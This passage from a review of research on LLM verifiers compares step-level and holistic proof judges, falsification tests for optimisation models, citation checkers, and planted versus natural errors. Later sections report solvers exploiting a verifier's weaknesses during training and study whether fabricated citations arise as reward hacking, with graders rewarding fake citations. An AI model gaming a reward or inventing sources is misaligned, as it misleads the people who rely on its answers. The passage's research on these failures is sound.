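| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 (95.0%) | 19 (95.0%) | No |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 (92.9%) | 13 (92.9%) | No |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 (100%) | 9 (100%) | No |
| Total | 95 | 90 (94.7%) | 79 (83.2%) | |

At first sight, the observed detection rates match the predicted error classes perfectly. The overall gap of 11.5 percentage points depends on the mix of errors, because a third of the proofs contain a hidden premise. If every class counted equally, the gap would be 7.6 points.

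### What the counts support

The step-level judges caught 12 proofs that the holistic judge missed, and the holistic judge caught one that they missed. Saldivar and Slivinski report p = 0.0017 from McNemar's test on these 13 disagreements. This is a one-sided value, the probability that at least 12 of the 13 would favour the step-level judges if the two methods were equally good. The test is usually reported as two-sided, which also counts equally uneven splits in the other direction and doubles the value to about 0.0034. The overall advantage is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

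The reported p-value for hidden premises alone is 0.008, which matches a test that treats the two sets of 32 verdicts as coming from different proofs. Both methods judged the same proofs, so a paired test is more appropriate. Given the totals, the disagreements split 10 to 1 (two-sided p = 0.012) if the one proof that only the holistic judge caught contains a hidden premise, and 9 to 0 (p = 0.004) if it doesn't. The evidence for an advantage on hidden premises is good either way.

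There is hardly any evidence that one method detects fabricated citations better than the other, because the gap comes from only two proofs, where one method caught the fabrication and the other missed it. If the methods were equally good and disagreed on two proofs, one of them would catch both half the time. The small test doesn't show a difference either, since both methods caught all six of its fabricated citations.

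The ties in the other classes are weak evidence too. Catching 19 of 20 errors is compatible with a long-run detection rate from 76% to 99%, and catching 13 of 14 with a rate from 69% to 99%. Two methods with quite different detection rates could easily tie on so few proofs.

The test also left almost no room for an advantage in these classes, because the holistic judge caught 41 of the 43 arithmetic, theorem and circularity errors. A perfect verifier could have caught only two more, compared with 12 more among the hidden-premise errors.

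### Would any better verifier produce the same pattern?

The step-level judges caught 12 of the 16 errors that the holistic judge missed, or 75%. The table applies that share to every class, which assumes the step-level judges are better overall but have no special strength in any class.

| Planted error | Missed by holistic judge | Extra catches expected at 75% | Net gain observed |
|---|---|---|---|
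| Hidden premise | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Fabricated citation | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Arithmetic error | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Misapplied theorem | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Circular reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This explanation fits every class to within one proof without using Saldivar and Slivinski's theory. The 75% comes from the same data, but it is the only number the explanation needs. The results therefore don't show whether the verifier specifically exposes hidden premises, or is better at catching every kind of error and had the most left to catch among hidden premises.

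Testing the theory directly would mean checking whether Theoria's advantage is larger in the predicted classes than elsewhere. At most two of the 13 disagreements fall outside the predicted classes, one in each direction. Even if both do, which is the case most favourable to the theory, the single disagreement that went against Theoria would fall outside those classes by chance 15% of the time (2 in 13).

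### Format, specialised judges and extra calls

Saldivar and Slivinski conclude that the rewritten format explains the difference, not the model's ability. Both methods used GPT-5.5, so a difference in ability is an unlikely explanation. But they note that the holistic judge lacked before-and-after states, specialised roles and division into steps. The step-level method also makes more calls, and each call is another chance to reject the proof.

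Extra calls alone could raise detection substantially. If each holistic reading independently caught 62.5% of hidden premises and one rejection were enough to reject the proof, two readings would catch 86% and three would catch 95%, compared with 91% for the step-level judges. Repeated readings by the same model tend to share their mistakes, as Kong and colleagues' eight-pass rule showed, so the real gain would be smaller.

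*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a method that checks proofs repeatedly without a new format. It checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as any check finds an error. These three rounds take at most seven checks. This version did better than the paper's other two, one of which only repeated the check on the whole proof, while the other only divided the proof into parts.

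Sun tested the effect of dividing a proof into steps separately from the effect of recording each step's premises. Reading one sentence at a time caught one more invalid proof than reading the whole proof, and also recording what each step depended on caught one more than that. Sun kept the prompts for the last two methods almost the same, but a gain of one proof is too small to show how much either change contributes.

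There is better evidence that rewriting helps by itself. Barkallah and colleagues removed the separate checks from their verifier, so that a single call graded the whole rewritten proof. On 200 competition proofs, this version beat a judge that read the original, although the full method did best. The comparison does not hold computation constant, because rewriting takes an extra call in which a model works through the proof.

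Barkallah and colleagues also varied the number of complete runs. On the research-level proofs, GPT-5.5 found 54% of errors when it read the originals, and repeated runs hardly raised that figure. With the rewriting method, repeated runs raised the detection rate from 66% to 71%. Repetition therefore does little to explain the rewriting method's advantage in that test. It made more difference with GPT-5.4 mini on the competition proofs, where both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs.

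So the format probably contributes to Theoria's advantage. But neither Sun nor Barkallah and colleagues report results for hidden premises separately, so their results do not show that the format helps most with the predicted error classes.

Another possibility is that the step-level judges are simply stricter. On the exam questions, Theoria declined 58 correct answers. The six sound controls in the small test are too few to rule this out. A verifier that wrongly rejected a third of sound proofs would still have about a 9% chance of accepting all six.

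The tests also do not measure the mechanism behind the prediction. The step-level judges missed 3 of the 32 hidden premises. The witnesses may have failed to expose those three, or the judges may have overlooked them once exposed. Testing whether rewriting works for the reason Saldivar and Slivinski give would require counting the premises that the witnesses exposed.

### Was the prediction made in advance?

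Saldivar and Slivinski say the prediction follows from their definitions and report that the results confirm it, but they cite no registration or other dated record of the prediction from before the tests. This matters because the theory could also have accommodated other results. For example, if the step-level judges had done better on misapplied theorems, the rule about unestablished conditions would have explained it.

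The hidden-premise result is more credible because it replicates an earlier finding, whether or not the theory came first. The small test had shown a gap only on hidden premises, and Saldivar and Slivinski ran the larger test to see whether that pattern held at scale. The gap on citations was new in the larger test.

### Tests that a correct answer cannot fail

A prediction can be much more precise when it comes from a proof. Changing the 5 to −5 in x² = 5x was one way to expose the division by x, because the same method then gives the wrong answer. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, by Haifeng Li and Mo Hai, develops this idea for planning and cost problems. A language model turns a word problem into a formulation, meaning a quantity to minimise or maximise and a list of constraints, and standard software finds the best plan. The formulation can run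 without errors and still describe the wrong problem. Li and Hai's verifier changes one of its numbers, solves it again and checks whether the answer moved in a possible direction.

Here is a made-up example.

> A charity must move at least 60 boxes. A van trip carries 10 boxes and costs $40. A truck trip carries 20 boxes and costs $100. The charity can make at most 4 van trips and at most 2 truck trips. What is the lowest possible cost?

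The cheapest plan is four van trips and one truck trip, for $260. The verifier could test a formulation of this problem by raising the limit on van trips from 4 to 8. Every earlier plan is still possible, so the lowest cost cannot rise. In a correct formulation, it falls to $240, for six van trips.

Suppose the language model wrote "at least 4 van trips" by mistake. The lowest cost is then $240, which looks plausible. When the verifier changes the 4 to an 8, the formulation requires eight van trips and the lowest cost rises to $320. No correct formulation could behave like this, so the verifier has proved there is a mistake without knowing the right answer.

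A test is sound if no correct formulation can fail it, but a sound test may still miss errors. If the verifier had raised the limit only to 5, the faulty formulation would still have used six van trips at $240 and passed.

This test also misses a limit that the model left out, because the cost is then $240 whatever the limit and never rises. A different test, setting the limit to zero, can reveal the omission. Two truck trips carry only 40 boxes, so a correct formulation then has no solution, while one without the limit still gives $240.

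Setting the limit to zero works as a test only if it makes the correct problem impossible. If the charity could make three truck trips, it could move all 60 boxes without vans, and the test would show nothing. Li and Hai therefore run the test only after solving a trusted formulation of the same problem to certify that a zero limit makes it impossible.

An earlier system, ReLoop, uses a rule of thumb instead of a precondition. It divides a capacity by 1,000 and, if the answer changes by less than 5%, flags the formulation, assuming the constraint is missing. If the charity's depot has room for 100,000 boxes, dividing by 1,000 leaves room for 100. The cost stays at $260, so ReLoop flags a correct formulation. Li and Hai prove that no threshold above zero removes such false alarms, while a threshold of zero flags nothing.

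### Errors that the tests cannot see

Li and Hai also prove that their tests will miss some errors. If a formulation wrongly doubles every cost, the charity's answer becomes $520, but every test still passes because all the answers double together. This error never changes which plan is best.

The verifier misses an added constraint that makes no difference at any of the values it tries. A spurious limit of 1,000 van trips would pass unless a test called for more trips than that. The limit could still matter to someone who later reuses the formulation for a much larger job.

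No test that changes a single number can detect that a formulation uses a number at the wrong scale, for example because of a mix-up of units. If the formulation multiplies the van price by 10, raising the price still raises the cost, as it should. Swapping the data of two interchangeable options can expose the mistake. Suppose 40 boxes must go by two couriers that each take up to 30, North at $4 a box and South at $6. The lowest cost is $180, and swapping the two prices doesn't change it. A formulation that multiplies North's price by 10 gives $580 before the swap and $720 after it.

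The theory gives conditions under which a particular test is certain to catch the remaining kinds of error. For example, a verifier catches a missing limit whenever setting that limit to zero should have made the problem impossible.

### Predicted and observed detection

Li and Hai built 326 sound formulations from the human annotations of NL4OPT, a collection of word problems. They then made 6,947 faulty versions, each with a single planted error. The errors were of 11 kinds, and each formulation had up to three faulty versions per kind. "With reference" means the verifier could use the annotated formulation to certify preconditions, and "without reference" means it had to rely on the faulty formulation's own structure. The last column gives results for their reimplementation of ReLoop's threshold rule.

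| Planted error | Faulty versions | Detected with reference | Detected without reference | Detected by threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint reversed | 849 | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint omitted | 846 | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Two limits swapped | 693 | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Term missing from the objective | 647 | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Minimise and maximise confused | 326 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
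| Rates attached to the wrong items | 720 | 27.1% | 26.8% | 78.5% |
| Limit fixed at its original value | 709 | 60.8% | 37.5% | 91.3% |
| Coefficient fixed at its original value | 755 | 38.8% | 38.8% | 94.8% |
| One number multiplied by 10 | 750 | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Whole objective doubled | 326 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Redundant constraint added | 326 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

The tests flagged none of the 326 sound formulations, which puts the long-run false alarm rate below about 1.2%. The threshold rule flagged 54.9% of those sound formulations. It flagged the same share of formulations with a doubled objective or a redundant constraint, so those errors did not affect its overall rate. Its high detection rates elsewhere look much less impressive given how often it flags sound formulations.

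As predicted, none of the tests flagged a doubled objective or a redundant constraint in 652 attempts. The swapping test caught nearly all the detected scale errors, also as predicted, but another test caught about 0.8% of them. Li and Hai attribute this exception to the reference formulation, which can certify a precondition that holds for the correct problem but fails for the mis-scaled one.

The tests detected 56.1% across the five core kinds of error (the top five rows). Preconditions explain many of the misses. For the five kinds of error whose detection depends most on preconditions, the tests caught 70.0% of the 1,515 faulty versions with a certified precondition and 23.5% of the other 2,162. They caught all 270 omitted constraints that met the precondition. For rates attached to the wrong items, they caught 48.4% with the precondition and none without it.

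The 48.4% detection rate neither confirms nor contradicts the theory. Under the theory, detection is certain only if a further condition holds, for example that the faulty formulation still uses the item in question. Li and Hai did not certify this condition for each case, so any rate would be consistent with the theory. The 270 omitted constraints are better evidence, because a single miss would have shown that something was wrong.

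Comparing answers would miss some of the planted errors. Of the 5,545 faulty versions with an error that should be detectable according to the theory, 1,321 still gave the correct optimal value. Checking against an answer key would catch none of these, while Li and Hai's tests caught 40.4%. Leaving out the charity's limit on truck trips would be an error of this kind, because the best plan uses only one truck trip and the answer would still be $260.

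### When the verifier has no trusted formulation

Without a trusted formulation, Li and Hai's tests detected no omitted constraints. A tester can set a limit to zero only if they know it exists, and an omitted constraint does not appear in the formulation being checked. The table implies that detection of the five core errors then falls from 56.1% to about 29%. The lower figure is a better guide to what a user could expect, because somebody who already had a trusted formulation would rarely need to check another one.

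One of their worked cases has the same gap. A bakery chain must choose which of three depots to operate and how to supply four stores, and the lowest cost is $2,760. The tests caught the error and identified both numbers when Li and Hai swapped a depot's capacity of 190 crates with a store's requirement of 110. But the tests did not detect the deletion of the rule that one depot can ship only if it is open, which lowered the cost to $2,150.

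The guarantee against false alarms also depends on knowing the role of each number in the problem. In the test on the 326 sound formulations, the roles and the formulations came from the same annotations, so they necessarily agreed. In ordinary use, a language model has to read the roles from the text. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, both read the roles and wrote the formulations, the tests flagged 155 of the 562 formulations that gave the correct optimal value.

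Li and Hai reviewed all 155 flags, with a language model assessing them first and people auditing part of the work. Five flags exposed a real misuse of a number, and another 31 were on formulations with some other fault. The other 119 were on formulations that were faithful to the text, flagged because the model had given numbers the wrong roles, such as labelling some amounts per unit as overall limits. Skipping tests whose assumed role conflicts with how the formulation uses the number cut the flags from 155 to 13, but also lowered the detection rate for wrong formulations from 27.6% to 15.9%.

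Even with correct roles, the software can reject a sound formulation because it has to use a specific price where the mathematics does not. One test makes an option extremely expensive and checks that the answer is the same as if the option were banned. Li and Hai in effect used prices of $1 million and $1 billion. They calculated that a sound formulation could fail if ruling out the option took a price above about $5 billion. In ten constructed cases, all of them sound, the six below that bound passed and the four above it failed, so the false alarms occurred where the calculation predicted.

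Of 108 formulations with planted errors, excluding the two invisible kinds, the tests caught 63, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a strong language model voting over five answers, caught 105. The tests caught only one error that the model missed, so they add little to detection here. However, they rejected none of the 60 sound formulations, while the model wrongly rejected 11.7%, and their flags come with a proof that something is wrong, provided the roles are right.

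### What each prediction rules out

A prediction says more if fewer results are compatible with it. The table lists what would have counted against each one.

| Prediction | Result that would contradict it | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Theoria catches more hidden premises | No advantage in a large enough test | 29 against 20 of 32 |
| Theoria catches more fabricated citations | No advantage in a large enough test | 20 against 18 of 20 |
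| Theoria has no advantage on arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems | A clear advantage, though at most two more catches were possible | 32 each of 34 |
| Li and Hai's tests pass every sound formulation if the roles are right and the values are within range | One false alarm | None in 326 |
| Their tests never flag a rescaled objective or an undetectable redundant constraint | One flag | None in 652 |
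| Their tests catch every omitted constraint with a certified precondition | One miss | None in 270 |

Saldivar and Slivinski predict where an advantage should appear but not how large it should be. A 5-point gap on hidden premises would have fitted their theory as well as the observed 28-point gap. HALLMARK's three tiers predict even less about verifiers because they rank errors by how much effort a person needs to expose them, not by how hard they are for a model to detect.

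Li and Hai's predictions are much harder to adjust after the fact, because readers can check the proofs. For the same reason, the experiment does not really test the theory. If the proofs are right, the zeros had to appear, and any exception would have pointed to a software bug or a planted error that did not meet the stated conditions. Theoria's prediction depends much more on experiments, because it is about how language models behave, which no proof can settle.

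Neither theory predicts an overall detection rate. The 56.1% figure depends on how often NL4OPT's problems meet the conditions for each test. A collection of problems with more spare capacity would probably give a lower figure, even though Li and Hai's proofs would all still hold.

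## Do verifiers catch models' own errors as well as planted ones?

We can expect a verifier that catches 95% of planted errors to catch 95% of a solver's own errors only if the two sets of errors are alike. They can differ in kind, subtlety and number per output. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort test sets for hallucination detectors by where the errors come from. Natural sets contain errors that models made unprompted, semi-natural sets contain errors that models made under conditions researchers arranged to provoke them, and synthetic sets contain errors that researchers constructed. They treat a score as dependent on both the detector and the test set, so a score on synthetic errors may not hold for natural ones.

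### How the mix of errors changes the total

The numbers in this example are invented. A verifier catches the same share of each type of error in both sets, and only the mix of error types differs.

| Error type | Detection rate | Share of planted errors | Share of natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | 98% | 40% | 10% |
| Arithmetic error | 90% | 40% | 15% |
| Hidden premise | 50% | 20% | 75% |
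| Overall detection rate | | 85% | 61% |

Each overall detection rate is an average of the rates for each error type, weighted by that type's share of the errors. Anyone who knows the mix of types among models' own errors can therefore reweight the results of a planted test, if the test gives a rate for each type.

The errors that models make on their own can be spread very unevenly across types. In *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 6,292 attempts by 13 AI models to turn word problems into optimisation models. They found errors in the decision variables in 1,126 attempts and errors in the objective in 92. The paper's catalogue lists 18 types of error for each, so a test that planted every type equally often would contain as many objective errors as variable errors, although variable errors were about 12 times as common in the models' own work.

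Reweighting corrects only for the mix of error types, so it does not help if the planted hidden premises are cruder than the ones solvers leave, or if natural outputs contain more errors each. Suppose a verifier has a 50% chance of noticing any one error, independently of the others. It would flag half of the outputs with one error, but 88% of those with three (1 − 0.5³).

### Fabricated references at NeurIPS 2025

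Naturally occurring fabricated references often have several faults. Ansari classified 100 of them, from 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, and labelled each with a main fault and a second one. The detection company GPTZero had flagged these references with its software, and its staff had checked them.

| Fault | As main fault | As second fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented work | 66 | 1 |
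| Real work partly corrupted | 27 | 3 |
| Working link or identifier that leads to a different paper | 4 | 29 |
| Unfilled placeholder, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | 4 |
| Plausible title that matches no real work | 1 | 63 |

Ansari gave every reference a second code, which partly guarantees the conclusion that all 100 references combine several faults. The most common pair of codes also counts much the same fault twice, because an invented work will usually have a title that matches no real work. Of the 66 wholly invented references, 50 have this pair. The 29 misdirected identifiers are better evidence of compound faults, since an invented reference need not carry a working link.

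One person did all the coding, and the sample included only references that GPTZero's software had flagged because it could not verify them. The software may have missed references with a single wrong word or author, so subtle errors could make up a larger share of the total than the table shows.

Ansari found that one nonexistent paper cited by the solver had also been cited in an early version of another preprint, whose authors later corrected it. A planted error would probably lack this history. The solver may have learned the reference from that preprint, and a verifier that searches the web could find the old reference list and mistake it for confirmation.

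### CiteTracer on synthetic and real cases

Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, tested their citation checker, CiteTracer, on both kinds of error. CiteTracer first extracts the references from a PDF, and a language model rechecks the extracted text against an image of each entry. CiteTracer then looks for evidence in stages, starting with the one that takes the least work and ending with the most general: a cache of known papers, any link in the reference, eight scholarly databases and finally a web search. It stops searching as soon as the evidence supports the reference.

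At each stage, fixed rules compare the reference with the records found, field by field. A language model examines any differences the rules cannot resolve, such as an unfamiliar abbreviation. The remaining cases go to one of three judges, one each for sound, uncertain and hallucinated references. CiteTracer labels each reference "real", "potential" or "hallucinated" and names the faulty field. "Potential" covers cases a person should check, such as "Kate" for "Katherine".

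The specialised judges matter most for these uncertain cases. When the researchers replaced them with one general judge, the F1 score for "potential" fell from 95.8 to 20.8.

For the synthetic test, the researchers used a language model to alter real references, usually changing one field in each. They kept 2,450 of 3,100 entries after quality checks. In 180 of these, they had added a detail such as a volume number that no database could confirm or contradict, so the correct label was "potential". The real test has 957 references that conference chairs had identified as fabricated, 807 from submissions that ICLR 2026 rejected and 150 from submissions to an unnamed conference.

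The headline result is 97.1% on both tests, but the two figures measure different things.

| | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| References given the correct detailed label | 2,379 of 2,450 (97.1%) | Not reported |
| Hallucinated references labelled as such | 1,154 of 1,156 (99.8%) | 929 of 957 (97.1%) |
| Sound references labelled hallucinated | 34 of 1,023 (3.3%) | No sound references in the set |

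In a like-for-like comparison, CiteTracer labelled 99.8% of planted cases and 97.1% of real ones as hallucinated. It labelled the other 28 real cases "potential", so it accepted none as sound. The rate for real cases was 98.6% at ICLR and 88.7% at the other conference.

CiteTracer's detection of planted errors carries over well to real ones, probably because it compares references with outside records. A wrong author contradicts the record whether a researcher planted the name or a solver invented it. The real cases may also be easier to detect because they offer more chances to find a contradiction. Those that CiteTracer detected had an average of 2.24 types of error each, while most synthetic cases had one.

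The selection of cases may also have helped CiteTracer. The chairs had already identified every real case, so the set contains no fabricated references they missed. The result is good evidence that CiteTracer recognises fabrications people have found, but weaker evidence that it recognises ones they overlook.

### Planted and natural errors in reasoning

The gap seems much larger in proofs, but the results come from different tests. Theoria's step-level judges caught 94.7% of planted errors, while the best detection rate on VerifierBench's model-written proofs was 73.3%, both with GPT-5.5. The 21-point difference does not measure how well detection carries over from planted errors to models' own, because the judging methods differed and VerifierBench favoured proofs on which a smaller model had given inconsistent results. Testing one verifier on both kinds of error, in proofs of similar difficulty,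 would be more informative. Ospanov and colleagues do not provide this comparison because they planted all their errors, both hand-made and model-made.

*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, tests judges on both planted and natural errors. It planted 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated rule, in sound solutions without changing any digits. None of the four judges labelled more than about a third of them as errors. In a separate step-matching task, judges accepted 90–97% of the incorrect steps written by each of most solvers. The tasks differ, so the figures don't give an exact gap, but natural errors seemed harder for these judges to catch than planted ones.

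### One verifier, both kinds of error

Software engineers asked the same question about mutation testing, which plants artificial bugs in code. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just and colleagues found that most real bugs, though not all, had counterparts among the artificial ones. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes a disagreement about artificial errors in machine translation. A 2021 project trained detectors on artificially corrupted text, and a 2023 paper replied that such errors differ fundamentally from natural ones, in which a translation may lose all connection to its source.

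The clearest recent comparison comes from a system that answers questions about databases. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) audited a verifier that withholds an answer if its confidence score is too low. GPT-5.1 wrote database queries to answer 1,534 questions. The researchers then planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. If an error changed the query, they ran the faulty query and had the model rewrite its answer to match.

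| Answers | Share withheld |
|---|---|
| Planted: nonexistent table, bad join between tables, placeholder code used as a value, or wrong number | 100% of each |
| Planted: wrong time window | 90.0% |
| Planted: wrong calculation, such as a sum for an average | 75.0% |
| Planted: question misread | 75.0% |
| Planted: part of the question unanswered | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.1's own wrong answers | 43.7% |
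| GPT-5.1's correct answers | 35.7% |

The verifier withheld 89% of the planted errors but only 43.7% of the natural ones. A different mix of error types can't explain the gap, because the verifier withheld at least 70% of the planted errors in each of the eight types. Many natural errors must be subtler than the planted ones or belong to none of the eight types.

The gap is even wider after excluding answers that the verifier would have withheld anyway. Of the answers it let through unaltered, it withheld 88% after an error was planted in them. Of the wrong answers it would otherwise have let through, natural errors led it to withhold only about 12%. This estimate assumes that it withholds wrong answers for unrelated reasons as often as it withholds correct ones.

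Venkat and Anjali used a language model to judge which of GPT-5.1's answers were wrong. A revised, more lenient version of that labeller reclassified 114 of the 410 "wrong" answers as right. If those 114 were really correct, and the verifier withheld them as often as other correct answers, the verifier's detection rate on natural errors would rise only to about 47%.

The verifier's most reliable checks look for errors that GPT-5.1 rarely makes, such as using a table that does not exist. More often, the model writes a valid query that answers a different question. Venkat and Anjali give the example of a query that counts an organisation's sites in one state. It returns 2 instead of the true number, 213, because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago. The query passes the checks because every table exists and the count is arithmetically correct.

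Verifiers may rank the same on planted errors and models' own errors even if their detection rates differ. Li, Guo and colleagues compared a single model with their OptArgus system, which has separate specialists for each part of an optimisation model. On 1,266 planted errors, OptArgus identified the right part in its first diagnosis 76.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the single model. On natural outputs, its F1 score for detecting faulty ones was 0.617, compared with 0.521. Comparing scores between the two sets means little because the measures differ, but OptArgus did better on both.

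Detectors trained on planted errors can also catch genuine ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors that a model had inserted into peer reviews, such as false statements about the paper under review. The researchers searched 1,161 untouched reviews by hand and found 20 genuine errors. One detector caught all 20, which is compatible with a long-run detection rate as low as 84%. But it also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound cases, so most of its flags were false.

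A detector can also learn the error rate of its training data. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector trained on a collection where 96% of examples contained hallucinations flagged too much on datasets where hallucinations were rarer, while one trained on a collection with few hallucinations flagged too little. Training sets with planted errors often contain far more errors than ordinary outputs, so detectors trained on them are likely to flag too much.

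Training on planted errors may not work even when they closely match natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted mistakes into multiplication exercises. The inserted mistakes included 95–99% of those the models made themselves, at similar frequencies, but training on them did not teach the models to correct their own work. Self-correction is harder than detection, so such training might still produce better detectors.

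### When a solver's answers have already passed the verifier

Using a verifier to choose which answers to keep changes the mix of errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a solver writes 1,000 answers and a verifier that never rejects a sound answer checks them all.

| Answers | Written | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 500 | 500 |
| With an arithmetic error (95% detected) | 400 | 20 |
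| With a hidden premise (20% detected) | 100 | 80 |

The verifier detects 400 of the 500 faulty answers, or 80%. Hidden premises make up a fifth of the errors before the check and four fifths of the 100 that remain afterwards. If the verifier checks the accepted answers again, it will detect only 35 of those 100 errors if its second reading is independent of its first, and none if it gives the same verdict each time.

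A test with planted errors estimates the 80%, but the accepted answers still contain the errors the verifier missed. This applies to any system that lets a solver revise its answer until a verifier accepts it, including Theoria.

Training a solver against a verifier can make the errors the verifier misses more common, because the solver learns to produce whatever passes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews 58 studies of reinforcement learning in which a verifier supplies the reward. The harm from a verifier's errors depended less on how common they were than on whether the solver could find and exploit them. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but when a solver could exploit a verifier's tendency to accept certain wrong answers, the solver's progress stalled or collapsed.

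A verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of answers at random may therefore be safer to train against than one that wrongly accepts 0.1%, if the 0.1% all contain the same persuasive phrase. The review concludes that a verifier's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its reliability during training. It recommends testing the verifier on the solver's own outputs and searching for weaknesses.

### Are fake citations a form of reward hacking?

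Fabricated citations could result from this kind of selection. If people or models reward answers that look well sourced without checking the sources, a solver could learn that an invented reference earns as much reward as a real one. This would be reward hacking, scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this idea with predictions and analysis registered in advance. The study used 900 questions about US case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and a third had no real work to cite. Twelve open models answered every question under four prompts, which produced 43,200 answers. The models came from three families, each with a base model, trained only to predict text, and three versions from later stages of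 training to follow instructions and satisfy preferences.

Asking for citations had a large effect. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| | Plain question | Question that asks for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Models with further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources produced far fewer fabrications than asking for citations, with a difference of 28 percentage points among the further-trained models, so length alone does not explain the increase. The base models mostly stopped citing anything when asked for sources, so their low figures do not show that they were careful. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, fabricated more when asked for sources.

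The more specific prediction failed. Naboulsi expected further training to increase fabrication most on questions about rarely cited works, where a real answer exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. Fabrication on those questions did rise, from 4.8% to 56.7%, but not significantly faster than on questions about well-known works. With the original twelve models, the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three models raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction.

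Most of the increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers. That stage does not optimise a reward, so the result counts against the simplest version of the reward-hacking explanation. Naboulsi also points out that a model may invent sources just because it was instructed to supply them and has none.

Another experiment tested whether a grader that doesn't check citations would encourage fabrication. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, but not on whether they were real. This grader scored the further-trained model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, close to chance. The grader was rewarding the number of citations, including fake ones.

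Naboulsi answers the title question with "possibly, but not proven". Settling it would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes.

The study also shows that a verifier can work on one set of data and fail on another. Its procedure accepted a citation without further review if a database check classed it as real, a rule that had worked on earlier data. In a hand-checked sample from the new answers, only 12 of 20 citations accepted this way were correct. Naboulsi had a language model with web search recheck 6,852 of the accepted citations, which raised the estimated fabrication rate for further-trained models asked for citations from 57.2% to 73.7%. The corrected figure is still uncertain, because about a fifth of the citations that the full procedure labelled fabricated were not, and it missed about a fifth of the real fabrications.

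### Blind spots that solver and judge share

A solver can correct mistakes it detects while writing, so even when no verifier has filtered its output, the errors that remain tend to be ones it did not detect. A judge built on the same model may miss them for the same reason. Planted errors have not gone through this selection, and the judge may detect them easily.

A judge may accept its own model's errors only because it is lenient towards all models, so acceptance alone doesn't show a shared blind spot. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, compares how often each model accepts its own wrong answers and those of other models. Its statistical analysis adjusts for how lenient each judge is and how persuasive each solver's errors are. The paper warns that any remaining preference for a model's own wrong answers could reflect a familiar style of answer as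 well as a shared blind spot.

Using a judge from another model family may not stop it from missing errors. In *EngTrace*, removing the judge from the solver's own family changed a solver's score by at most 0.006, so judges barely favoured solvers from their own family, but they still accepted most incorrect steps. Models from different companies may learn the same misconception from similar training data, or all be poor at noticing a certain kind of error.

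Some verifiers run a solver on the same question several times and rate answers that vary as less reliable. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) separates "flickering" errors, where the wrong answer changes each time, from "ghost" errors, where the model keeps repeating the same one. Such verifiers have more difficulty detecting ghost errors because they treat consistency as a sign of truth.

Venkat and Anjali's second test suggests that repeated errors are common. GPT-5.1 answered another collection of database questions, and 73 of the 983 answers that the researchers could label were wrong. For about 40 of those 73, at least four of the model's five attempts produced the same wrong result. A verifier that relied on agreement alone would have shown these answers without a warning.

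Adding one answer per question from Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped separate right answers from wrong ones, so the two models did not have exactly the same blind spots. But adding models does not help when none of them has access to the fact needed. In the example of the 213 sites, every model could read the same misleading column and agree on 2, because only the people who maintain the database know the column is out of date.

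## How many false alarms does detection cost?

A verifier can catch nearly every fabricated citation and still be wrong about most of the references it flags. Fabricated citations are rare, so even a small false alarm rate among genuine references can produce more false flags than correct ones.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 references and 200 of them (2%) are faulty. On the HALLMARK benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from memory, detected 47.6% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 5.0% of sound ones. At those rates, it would flag 95 of the 200 faulty references and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, would be 95 out of 585, or about 16%.

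HALLMARK's best cascade detected 99.0% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of sound ones. In a set of 200 faulty references and about 9,800 sound ones, it would miss two faulty references and flag 363 sound ones. Only 198 of its 561 flags would be correct, a precision of about 35%.

The size of the conference makes no difference. If a share p of the references is faulty, and the verifier has detection rate d and false alarm rate f, its right flags are in proportion to pd and its wrong ones to (1 − p)f, as in the precision formula. Dividing one by the other separates the verifier from the material it checks:

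right flags / wrong flags = p/(1 − p) × d/f.

The ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate, d/f, is a property of the verifier, and is about 9.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 27 for the cascade. If a verifier already detects 90% of fakes, detecting more can raise the ratio by at most a ninth, while halving its false alarm rate would double it. For half of its flags to be right, its false alarm rate must be roughly as low as the share of references that are faulty.

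### How common fabricated citations are

Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic share for a conference. Most of the large audits find a lower share, though they do not count the same thing.

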